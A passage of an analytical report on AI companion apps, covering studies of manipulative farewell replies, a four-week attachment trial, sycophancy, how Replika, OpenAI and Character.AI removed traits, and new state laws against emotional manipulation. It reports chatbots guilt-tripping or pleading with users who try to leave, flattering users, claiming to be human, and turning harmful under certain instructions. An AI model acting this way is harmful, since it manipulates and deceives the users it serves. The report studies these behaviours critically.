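At the rates in the earlier example, an extra 82 seconds of chat would cost the company about a fifth of a cent in computing and earn it about a third of a cent in advertising. A rise in monthly churn from 10% to 11% would reduce a subscriber's value by about $15.

The "I need you" and grabbed-arm replies therefore look bad for business as well as rude, if people do what they said they would. That is uncertain, because participants were judging an invented app from a single exchange. A real user who has spent months with a character may forgive a clingy goodbye or even like it. Even after the neutral reply, participants rated their intention to quit at 46 out of 100 on average, which suggests that many had little wish to use such an app in the first place.

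The hint about one more thing is more attractive commercially because it prolonged conversations the most and didn't significantly raise participants' intention to quit or complain. De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. But participants in his own study rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, which suggests that they noticed something and didn't mind much. In his 2026 talk, De Freitas said that curiosity is less likely to keep people in a conversation if they perceive a manipulative intent, so a hint that appeared every night might soon stop working.

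The farewell study is good evidence that manipulative replies to a goodbye keep people from leaving right away. It is much weaker evidence that these replies earn money, because no experiment has yet followed real customers to see whether the replies affect how long customers keep paying.

### What Flourish suggests about choice

Flourish gave no manipulative replies in 200 attempts to say goodbye. If its true rate were 2%, the chance of seeing none would be less than 2%, so the result is unlikely to be luck. A model may have learned clingy farewells from human writing, but the company that builds the companion can evidently prevent them.

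De Freitas and colleagues expected this result because Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a social purpose as well as profit, and markets itself as an aid to well-being. At the time of the audit, it was also the only one of the six without paid extras. This fits the idea that the commercial incentive explains the difference, but Flourish differs from the others in too many other ways for one comparison to settle it. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters, many of which users had presumably written, and a character written as a possessive boyfriend will naturally object when a user leaves, while a wellness assistant has no such role.

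Replika is a better comparison because it also offers a single supportive companion rather than a catalogue of characters. Its rate of 31% is hard to attribute to users' taste for drama. Chai had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps, even though it had openly trained its chatbot for engagement. The published training dates from 2023 and the system may have changed since, but a company's desire for engagement doesn't reliably predict how its characters say goodbye.

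The audit can't show where any of the replies came from, and De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether designers knew about them. Designers could hardly have stayed unaware for long, because Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) publicised the findings that September, along with De Freitas's advice that developers reconsider the tactics. The Trinity College team still found similar replies in its audit that November. Only Replika was in both audits, so for the other apps the results show that such replies are common, not that developers refused to change them.

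### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot

The farewell experiments lasted minutes, but attachment takes longer to form. In the most informative trial so far, Kirk and colleagues followed 2,028 British adults for four weeks as each talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday.

The researchers controlled the chatbot's manner with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers they added to or subtracted from the model's internal calculations to make it more or less eager for a relationship. Users can sometimes argue a chatbot out of a manner set by written instructions, but they can't do so with a steering vector. The settings ranged from −1 to +1. At +1, the model joked, claimed feelings and experiences, revealed more about itself over time and showed interest in the user. At −1, it was cold and formal. The researchers gave each participant one of five settings at random,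 and assigned them to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and came to like the others slightly more. But their attachment grew. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when their conversations ended, which the researchers used as a measure of separation distress. These ratings averaged 6 points higher with relationship-seeking AI and rose over the month in every group, more steeply with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access.

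Relationship-seeking AI also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by about 6 points. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as in a parallel study where 1,506 people had a single conversation, so good manners alone may not explain the goodbyes.

So people came to like the relationship-seeking chatbot less but mind its absence more. A company that relies on first impressions will therefore overestimate how much people want warmth. One that asks long-term users how much they enjoy the product may well reduce the warmth, while one that tracks only whether they return may never learn that their enjoyment has declined. The trial can't directly show that people keep returning as their enjoyment declines, because participants had agreed to come back every weekday.

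Kirk and colleagues also looked for individuals who wanted the chatbot more over time but liked it less, a pattern they regard as a sign of dependency, though it is not a diagnosis of addiction. They found it in 23% of participants, but about a quarter of people would show it if both measures drifted up or down at random. The comparison between groups is more informative, with one additional person showing the pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. For personal conversations with a relationship-seeking chatbot, the combination closest to a companion app, there was one additional case for every 11 people.

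The effects are moderate, but participants were exposed for only ten minutes a day, far less than the two hours that Character.AI reported. The participants also represented the general population. People who seek out a companion may respond more strongly, or may already have found a use for it that suits them.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial in 2025, in which 981 people used ChatGPT by text or voice. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the kind of conversation. The heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people. But participants decided how long to talk, so the trial can't separate the effect of heavy use from the tendency of lonely people to use a chatbot more.

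### Relief from loneliness

Companions relieve loneliness for a while. In experiments that De Freitas summarises in his working paper, talking to one helped more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. It helped mainly because people felt heard. Participants who talked to a companion every day for a week felt less lonely after each session, but the benefit did not build up across sessions.

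De Freitas also cites a study in which daily texting with a randomly chosen peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot. He points out that the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage. However, a six-week study of college students found that those with a wellness companion felt less lonely and more connected to their university than those without one. In a survey of Replika users, 3% said the app had helped stop them from killing themselves. A survey can't verify this, but if even some of these reports are true, the benefit is very large.

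Kirk and colleagues found no such gain over a month. Relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale right after a conversation, but the advantage faded. After four weeks, its effect on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being was 0.00 standard deviations (±0.05), and its effect on loneliness and social connection was 0.04 (±0.06). These estimates are precise enough to rule out all but a very small benefit. People who discussed personal matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

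That trial used a colder chatbot as the comparison, so it doesn't show how people would have fared without any chatbot. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely (an estimated effect of −0.10), met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Two weeks after they resumed using AI, the difference in loneliness was −0.16. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and some asked other people for help during the break. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the comfort of a companion, but it suggests that even an assistant with no romantic persona can replace some human contact.

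These findings are compatible because a conversation can relieve someone's loneliness for an evening without making them less lonely a month later. The immediate relief is good evidence against treating every companion as harmful, but it doesn't show that a stronger attachment brings a greater benefit. De Freitas wants longer studies of whether companions replace human company, and he notes that the best four-week trial and the best 12-month survey both lacked a comparison group that used no AI.

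### Telling useful attachment from a retention device

De Freitas doesn't want to prevent attachment. In his interview with Karpas, he compares a healthy attachment to returning to a good friend, and an unhealthy one to being in a relationship with someone who is abusive or constantly needs attention. He would keep features that support users, such as constant availability and empathetic replies, and remove pretended distress, guilt and restraint when users leave.

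Separating pleas not to leave from features such as empathy and validation is a sensible start, because such pleas rarely benefit the user, but the line is not always clear. The relationship-seeking chatbot in Kirk and colleagues' trial increased separation distress without being designed to plead with users or restrain them. Availability and empathy can also keep customers who gain nothing from staying. Validation, which De Freitas would keep, can turn into the kind of flattery that makes people less willing to apologise.

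We can't tell the two kinds of attachment apart by how long people stay, just as we can't by how often they return to ChatGPT. The best evidence would be what happens to users' lives when a company removes a feature. Suppose Juno's makers randomly divide new subscribers into two groups. When users say good night, Juno says it back to one group and tells the other that she hates being alone. The company then follows both groups for six months, including those who cancel. It records cancellations and regularly asks users about loneliness, time spent with other people and whether they wish they used the app less.

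If the pleading version keeps more subscribers but they are no better off, or wish they had left, the plea serves the company. If they are also less lonely and see their friends as often as before, the attachment probably serves them as well. A modest sample of about 3,200 people in each group would give the company an 80% chance of detecting a fall in monthly churn from 10% to 8%. Half as many would give it the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in loneliness.

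A mixed result would be harder to judge. Some users might be happier because they feel needed by Juno, but also see less of their families. The company could explain what the feature does and let users switch it off. If most of those who understood the choice kept it on, and could still leave when they wanted to, it would be hard to call the plea just a trick. If most switched it off, the company would know it had been retaining people with something they didn't want.

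## What happens when companies remove the traits

Removing a trait such as Juno's pleas at bedtime is technically hard if engineers can't do it without damaging something else, and commercially hard if the company loses customers or income as a result.

### Fixes for each origin

How hard a trait is to remove depends on where it came from. If it was written into the prompt, the company can delete the instruction, but the trait can remain. Without the jealousy lines, Ani's prompt would still call her codependent and crazy in love. Models also tend to continue in the style of the earlier conversation, so a character with months of jealous scenes in her history may stay jealous. Clearing the history would help, but it would also erase memories that the user values.

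Traits that users write into characters call for moderation. The company can rewrite the character's description, label the character honestly or remove it from the site. Filtering descriptions for words such as "possessive" catches only careless creators, because "he likes to know where you are" produces much the same character. Checking the character's replies would catch more, but it would also block jealous scenes that some adults have chosen.

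To remove a selected trait, developers have to change what the training rewards, for instance by dropping thumbs-up clicks or penalising flattery. The trait can then return through the A/B tests. Suppose Juno's makers take the clicks out of the reward, train ten new versions and launch the one with the best retention. The versions will differ a little in how much they flatter, and if flattery brings users back, the version they launch will probably be one of the more flattering ones.

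Developers can't remove an inherited trait by deleting an instruction or reward, so they train against the behaviour itself, usually with examples of better replies. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tried a more direct method on two small open models. They found steering vectors, like the one Kirk's team used for relationship-seeking, for traits such as sycophancy. Subtracting such a vector from a finished model reduced the trait but also made the model less capable. Adding the vector during training worked better. Because the vector already pushed the model towards flattery, training on flattering text changed the model itself less, and it flattered less once the researchers removed the vector. They did not try this on jealousy or neediness.

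Training against a trait can also remove something customers want. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmer models agreed with more of their users' mistakes, which suggests that training a companion hard against agreement may make it colder.

### Testing before release

Since OpenAI released its April 2025 update without a test for flattery, researchers have published several tests of companion behaviour.

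*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025), a test by researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, uses 368 prompts to elicit 31 kinds of behaviour drawn from psychological theory and users' own accounts. It classes each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or neutral. All four model families tested (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4) reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries, though they differed markedly in when they set boundaries. The test measures how often a model gives each kind of reply, not whether the replies harm users. A kind reply to a lonely person can count as reinforcing, and a cold model could score well without helping anybody.

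*HumaneBench* (2025), by Building Humane Technology, is more informative about companion apps because it varies the system prompt. It tested 15 models on 800 realistic situations, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. Each model answered under its normal settings, under instructions to put the user's well-being first, and under instructions to disregard it. Every model did better when told to protect well-being, but about two-thirds became actively harmful when told to disregard it, and only four still performed well. Even under normal settings, most models encouraged users who showed signs of unhealthy use to keep chatting.

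A company can make its companion more considerate by adding a sentence of plain English to the system prompt. The same method can undo much of a model's careful training when a company builds on another developer's model.

Both benchmarks use short exchanges, whereas a companion relationship may last for months. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Small tests also tend to miss behaviour aimed at a few people. If a model manipulates only the most susceptible 2% of users, as in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, a test with 20 randomly chosen simulated users has a 67% chance of including none of them (0.98²⁰). With 200 users, the chance is below 2%, but someone still has to read individual replies instead of relying on the average.

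A test also has to be able to stop a launch. OpenAI released the April update despite its testers' doubts.

### What companies promise about engagement

On 4 August 2025, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI wrote that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. It introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. The post also said that OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that the product is useful. The flattering April update had stood out on that measure. OpenAI's October goal of increasing daily users by 5% is therefore compatible with the policy as written.

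OpenAI made a more specific commitment on 27 October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It added emotional reliance to its standard pre-launch tests. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, which is about 1.2 million people if 800 million use it each week. On a set of difficult conversations about reliance, its updated model behaved as intended 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version of GPT-5. The improvement shows that a developer can change this behaviour quickly when it tries. But OpenAI defined the desired behaviour, chose the conversations and built the automatic grader, and the score doesn't measure how attached users became afterwards.

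In the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, Anthropic says Claude should not flatter users or try to increase engagement or reliance for its own sake. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. If a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too. Operators can give Claude a different name and personality but may not turn it against its users' basic interests.

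Evidence that Claude follows the constitution is mixed. Two Claude models were among the four that held up on HumaneBench, though that test came before the constitution. All 102 models in the September 2026 survey, including Claude Fable 5.1, flattered people on average. Anthropic also gives up less by making this promise than a companion company would. In its own June 2025 study, companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of Claude conversations.

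Outsiders can test a finished model, but they can't see why a company launched it. The most convincing evidence of the company's motives would be a record of versions it rejected even though they increased return visits. The closest example is OpenAI's withdrawal of the April update, which came after two days of public ridicule.

### Replika's erotic role-play, 2023

Luka, the company behind Replika, sold erotic role-play as part of a subscription that cost about $70 a year. In January 2023, Vice reported complaints about Replika companions making unwelcome sexual advances. On 2 February, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Within days, Replika companions everywhere began to deflect sexual messages. The timing suggests that the order caused the change, but doesn't prove it.

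Luka had given its users no warning. Many described their companions as lobotomised, and moderators of the main Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that users who felt the removal of one feature had turned their companion into somebody else were more likely to mourn the old companion and thought less of the new version.

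About seven weeks later, on 24 March, Luka's founder Eugenia Kuyda announced that anyone who had joined before 1 February could return to the old version. She wrote that some users had suffered a loss and that the only remedy was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". New customers did not get the feature, and in June Luka launched a separate romance app called Blush.

Luka published no figures for cancellations, but Reuters reported at the time that Replika had about 250,000 paying subscribers. If all of them paid the annual price, they brought in about $17.5 million a year, and losing a tenth of them would have cost Luka about $1.75 million a year. When Luka reversed its decision, it restored the feature only for people who already had a relationship with their Replika, so it evidently thought refusing newcomers would cost less. A company that wants to leave out a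 trait should probably do so before anyone has grown attached to a character that has it.

### GPT-4o, 2025–2026

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day. The main purpose was to replace a confusing list of models with one, but the change also reduced flattery. On prompts OpenAI had designed to elicit flattery, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5.

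Some users complained that GPT-5 was curt, and others said they had lost a friend or partner. Sam Altman announced the next day that paying users would get GPT-4o back, and that OpenAI would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it. Free users did not get it back. About a week later, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer, adding phrases such as "Good question", and reported that its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

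The restoration was only partial. In September, OpenAI began switching some emotional conversations from GPT-4o to a newer model partway through, and users objected when they noticed. In October, Altman promised a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o for those who asked for it, but said this was "not because we are usage-maxxing".

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users petitioned against this, and some mourned the loss of a companion the day before Valentine's Day. This time OpenAI retired the model on schedule. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models let people adjust how warm ChatGPT sounds.

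The 0.1% figure understates the remaining demand because only paying users could choose the model. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be about 2% of paying users. OpenAI has not disclosed how many people cancelled in August or February, so the commercial cost is unknown. The attempts suggest that notice and an adjustable replacement make a removal easier to sustain, though it must also have helped that less attached users drifted to newer models in the six months between the two attempts.

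### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI made a different kind of correction. It left the characters much as they were and removed a group of users.

Character.AI had already tried milder measures. It announced steps to block sexual conversations with minors in October 2024, on the day the family of a Florida teenager who had killed himself sued it, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. It later added reports for parents, a filtered set of characters and notices about time spent, and use by under-18s fell after these changes, according to Dataconomy's *Character AI is closing the door on under 18 users* (2025).

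On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first limit minors to two hours of chat a day, then progressively reduce the limit. It would also introduce age checks and offer teenagers videos, stories and streams instead, according to the same report. SiliconANGLE (2025) expected the ban to affect about 10% of the company's 20 million users.

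When Character.AI's age restriction took effect, Jones reported in *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that teenagers were upset. Child-safety advocates praised the decision, but Bloomberg Government, in *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025), noted questions about how the company would verify ages. The following January, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) alleged in a complaint that the ban applied only to users who reported being under 18.

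The Tech Justice Law Project (2025), which represents the Florida teenager's mother, objected that the ban left in place the design features that make people, including adults, emotionally dependent. A few conversations from November 2026 support this. When the legal scholar Andelka Phillips asked a Character.AI character whether it was human, it replied "Yes, I am", and another playing Oscar Wilde claimed to feel pain and joy. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips reports a plain denial from Pi, another chatbot. The Character.AI replies show that its characters still claimed human feelings. They are not necessarily deceptive, since somebody who opens a chat with Oscar Wilde may well want him to stay in character.

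### The bankruptcy and the sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, almost a year after it announced the ban, but the accounts suggest other causes. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company told the court it could not generate enough cash because of its high costs, together with possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators. It spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. By 2026 it had cut this to about $7 million by renting cheaper chips and adapting freely available models instead of developing its own.

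Revenue reached a record $5.3 million a month in August 2026, nine months after the ban took full effect. Subscriptions grew too. Rijo reported in December 2024 that the service had about 139,000 paying subscribers, and its subscription income in August 2026 equals what roughly twice that many would pay at full price.

The ban may still have kept revenue lower than it would otherwise have been. In August 2026, the company earned about 44 cents per monthly user. At that rate, the 2 million minors in the October 2025 estimate would have brought in roughly $0.9 million a month. The company was losing $8–9 million a month and spending about 58 cents per monthly user on computing, more than it earned from them. Unless minors paid much more than adults or cost much less to serve, losing them probably reduced the deficit.

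The drop in users fits this account less neatly. The company reported about 20 million monthly users when it announced the ban and 12 million in its bankruptcy filing, a drop four times the estimated number of minors. Many minors may have registered as adults and left when the age checks caught them. Adults may have disliked the checks, the advertisements or the cheaper models. The two totals may also not be comparable, since the filing doesn't date the lower one. Even if all 8 million missing users had been minors, they would have brought in about $3.5 million a month at the average rate, less than half of the loss.

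Lawsuits and regulators also frightened off investors, according to Rijo. Losing them may have mattered more than the ban, because Character.AI had always depended on outside money. Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that investors valued the company at more than $1 billion in 2023, when it had no revenue. But the earliest of these lawsuits came a year before the ban and concerned the conversations the ban was meant to stop.

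In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company warned that it would close the platform if no suitable buyer appeared. Disney offered $20 million, but only for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims. The winning bid for the platform, from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The bankruptcy court is due to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December 2026.

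Nobody has reversed the ban. Under the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or data. State attorneys general told the court in October that any sale must deal with child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The new owner has promised to maintain existing safety standards, but the platform was losing money, so the owner will have to find more income or cut costs further.

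### Why one firm may not act alone

According to eWeek, Karandeep Anand, then Character.AI's chief executive, told CNBC when he announced the ban that he hoped it "raises the bar for everybody else". A company that gives up something profitable has a commercial reason to want its rivals to follow, though he may also have meant this as a moral appeal.

Suppose two companies, Alpha and Beta, sell similar companions with the same profitable flaw, such as Juno's pleas at bedtime. Each decides whether to remove it. The table gives their profits in invented units, with Alpha's first.

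| | Beta removes the trait | Beta keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha removes the trait** | 10, 10 | 6, 13 |
| **Alpha keeps it** | 13, 6 | 9, 9 |

If Beta removes the trait, Alpha earns 13 by keeping it and 10 by removing it. If Beta keeps it, Alpha earns 9 by keeping it and 6 by removing it. Alpha earns 3 more by keeping the trait in either case, and Beta faces the same choice. In this prisoner's dilemma, both companies keep the trait and earn 9 each, although each would earn 10 if neither had it.

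Both companies will remove the trait if the expected penalty for keeping it, which is the chance of having to pay multiplied by the amount, is above 3. A 10% chance of losing 20 is an expected penalty of only 2, so both keep the trait and now earn 7 each, without any benefit to users. A 10% chance of losing 40 is an expected penalty of 4, so each company earns more by removing the trait, whatever the other does. Both then earn 10, which is more than they earned before there was any penalty. A company in this position could sensibly ask for a rule against the trait in its own product, provided that the rule also bound its rival.

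If only Alpha faces the penalty, it removes the trait and earns 6 while Beta earns 13. This is a realistic worry because the market has hundreds of apps, and a large American company is much easier to sue than a small developer abroad.

Two companies that compete for years might both leave the trait out even without a penalty, if each promises to do so for as long as the other does. A company that breaks the promise gains 3 once, then loses 1 in every later period because both companies have the trait again. If it values profit in the next period at d times profit now, the later losses are worth d ÷ (1 − d), so breaking the promise gains nothing overall when d is at least 0.75. A financially healthy company deciding every quarter would easily meet that condition. But system prompts are usually hidden, so a company may not notice that its rival has broken the promise. A company that is running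 out of cash also has little reason to care about next year's profit.

### How well the game fits

Character.AI's ban fits the game fairly well if adults and minors count as separate markets. Minors were a small share of reported users, and the lawsuits centred on harm to them. The expected penalty for leaving the product unchanged could easily have been larger than the gain for minors and smaller than the gain for adults, and the company changed its product only for minors. The game is less useful for explaining what followed, because a company's better option can still lose money.

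Replika fits the game less well. In the game, a company that removes a trait loses customers to a rival that still has it. Some of Replika's users did look for other apps, but much of the anger came from people who wanted their own companion back, which no rival could sell them. Luka would have faced that anger even without competitors, so the game understates how hard it is to remove a trait from an existing product.

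GPT-4o competed with OpenAI's own newer model. OpenAI restored GPT-4o when demand was strong and removed it once most users had stopped using it. By then, keeping it meant running an extra model for a small group while families were suing OpenAI over conversations with it. The payoffs in the game are fixed, but in practice the 3 that a company gains by keeping a trait can shrink as customers get used to something else.

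The table leaves out some of the reasons companies have to remove a trait. One is reputation, which was a reason OpenAI withdrew its April update. Reputational pressure works best when a trait is obvious to everybody, and poorly when it affects few people or the people affected enjoy it.

PYMNTS points out that computing costs rise with every conversation. A company that loses money on each hour of chat therefore has a reason to stop its characters from delaying goodbyes, but no reason to reduce attachment.

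Business customers may be the most reliable restraint on flattery. A firm that pays for a coding assistant wants to know when its program doesn't work, and one that uses a chatbot to check contracts loses money if the chatbot agrees with a mistake. OpenAI and Anthropic sell businesses the same models that individuals talk to, so they have a commercial reason to train those models not to flatter. That reason doesn't extend to a companion persona built on top of the model. xAI can sell businesses a serious Grok and still offer individuals the companion Ani, because the two differ largely in their system prompts.

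## Laws against emotional manipulation by chatbots

A large enough penalty can make it cheaper for a company to remove a profitable trait from a chatbot than to keep it. But as of December 2026, most American laws that restrict flattery or feigned distress in chatbots have not yet taken effect, and they mainly protect minors.

Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. New York and California have since enacted stricter laws, which also start in 2027.

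Some laws against emotional manipulation by chatbots only require companies to disclose that the user is talking to a machine, while others forbid particular behaviours. The European Union forbids manipulation that has harmful effects. People who have been harmed can also sue, usually under much older law.

### Disclosure

Since 5 November 2025, companies that offer AI companions in New York have had to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) requires this notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours in a long one. *Section 1701 Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires companies to try to detect suicidal remarks and refer the user to a crisis service. These duties protect adults as well as minors, and they apply without proof that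 the company meant to deceive. They do not restrict flattery or displays of jealousy by the companion.

California's first companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), has applied since 1 January 2026. For users in general, it requires companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake it for a human. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material and remind the user every three hours to take a break. According to a California Legislature committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have banned reward systems that foster addictive use, but the final law has no such ban.

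Many users already know what these notices tell them. People who choose Ani from a menu of anime characters presumably understand that she is software, and Carlos reminded her of it without effect. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, labelling a reply as AI-written did not significantly weaken the effect of flattery. Someone who uses Character.AI for its reported average of two hours a day would also never see a three-hour reminder. Pincus told Washington legislators in *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments* that a notice every three hours could not counter a chatbot that constantly refers to itself as "I".

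Disclosure is still worth having because it takes little effort and some characters do claim to be human, as one on Character.AI did to Phillips in November 2026. From January, Washington's new law requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop companions from claiming to be human to any user, including adults. The EU's AI Act also has a disclosure rule, scheduled to apply from August 2026, except where it is obvious that the user is dealing with AI. These rules do not prevent a companion that is openly artificial from pleading with a user to stay.

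### Bans on particular behaviours

Washington State's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) comes closest to describing the clingy farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. From 1 January 2027, it will require companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" if they know a user is a minor or direct the chatbot at minors. These techniques include simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user tries to end a conversation, cut down on use or delete their account. They also include romantic bonds, prompts to return for companionship, and requests for gifts framed as necessary to maintain the relationship.

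Some items in the law depend on the company's purpose, and others don't. Excessive praise counts only if it is "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use", but simulated distress at a goodbye counts whatever the reason for it. A company therefore has the same duty to prevent pleading whether it wrote the pleas itself or its model learned them from romance novels. The law is harder to apply to flattery. A company in OpenAI's position in April 2025 could argue that it never designed the praise, because training on users' clicks had produced it. The state could answer that a company makes praise part of the design when it sees the praise raise retention and then ships it. The law doesn't define "designed", so a court would have to decide.

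Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (Oregon Legislative Assembly, 2026) takes effect on the same day. It applies when a company knows or "has reason to believe" that a user is a minor. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, considers this broader than the tests in Washington's law and California's SB 243, because a company may have to act on signs of a user's age. The company must take reasonable measures against messages meant to arouse guilt or sympathy in a minor who wants to leave, and against rewards or affirmations given "with the purpose of" reinforcing behaviour or maximising time spent with the companion. The purpose of a reward or affirmation is often hard to prove, but Chai's researchers published a paper saying that they trained for engagement.

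Oregon's law covers companion software only if it is designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a personal dialogue. A clingy character that never asks such questions may therefore fall outside the law. The ban on simulating "emotional dependence" is also part of a rule against statements that would make a reasonable person believe the chatbot is human, so a company could argue that a clearly labelled AI girlfriend doesn't violate it because users aren't misled. A court might well reject this argument, since it would leave the ban with little effect.

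New York's second law is much broader. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features". These include flattery or sycophancy, emotional appeals, and outputs suggesting that the chatbot experiences human emotions or has a personal relationship with the user. The list also includes using personal information that the user disclosed in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before.

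S9051B does not generally require proof of intent. It covers design features that generate the listed outputs "at any point" in an interaction, whether the behaviour came from an instruction, a training signal or human text. A company could still argue that one stray reply is not a "design feature". The law also applies to most general-purpose chatbots, since it covers any generative AI with a language interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. It exempts internal business use and customer-service or technical tools that can't discuss anything else.

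Under California's newer law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies that admit minors must take reasonable measures from 1 July 2027 to stop a companion from simulating romantic interest in them, claiming to be capable of emotion or encouraging reliance on it for emotional support. They must also take reasonable measures to prevent "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". For minors, the default settings must switch off notifications and most memory of earlier conversations, and limit chat to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

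SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors. The deletion has no start date of its own, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for new California laws. The replacement duties start six months later. Unless the legislature fixes this, California will have fewer specific protections for minors in the first half of 2027 than it has now.

The table compares the laws by what they restrict. None of them mentions jealousy by name.

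| Law and start date | Jealousy | Flattery | Attachment | Adults | Proof of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's first law, November 2025 | No | No | No | Notice and crisis referral | No |
| California SB 243, January 2026 | No | No | No | Notice and crisis referral | No |
| Washington HB 2225, January 2027 | If romantic, or used to hold the user | Excessive praise | Romance, pleas at goodbye, isolation | Notice and crisis referral | For praise and isolation |
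| Oregon SB 1546, January 2027 | If it simulates dependence or romance | Some affirmations | Dependence, pleas at goodbye | Notice and crisis referral | For affirmations |
| New York S9051B, January 2027 | As an emotion or emotional appeal | Yes | Any claimed relationship | Only until an age check | No |
| California SB 1119, July 2027 | If romantic, or a claim to feel emotion | If excessive | Romance, reliance | Only if the company hasn't determined users' ages | No, but it raises the maximum fine |

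Connecticut takes a different approach. Tobey and colleagues report that its law forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. A company would find it hard to argue that it couldn't have foreseen clingy farewells after researchers had found them in five popular apps.

### One message under New York's law

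Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a 16-year-old girl in Buffalo tells Juno, the invented companion, about her boyfriend. The next day Juno writes to her, "Why are you with him and not me?"

Juno is a covered companion because it is generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation. The question is an emotional appeal, though not flattery, and it implies that Juno has a personal relationship with the girl and feels jealous. Saying that Juno is plainly a fictional character would not help the company, because the law covers fictional characters that seem to experience human emotions. The message also uses something personal from an earlier session, which is a separate listed feature.

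The company may provide such features only if it doesn't know that the user is a minor and has used an approved method to determine that she isn't one. The message is therefore unlawful if the company knows she is 16 or has never checked her age. Ticking a box to say she is an adult doesn't count as a check. If an approved check wrongly classes her as an adult, the company is protected until it actually knows she is a minor. The law doesn't settle whether the company "knows" her age when she mentions her tenth-grade homework to Juno and no employee reads what she wrote.

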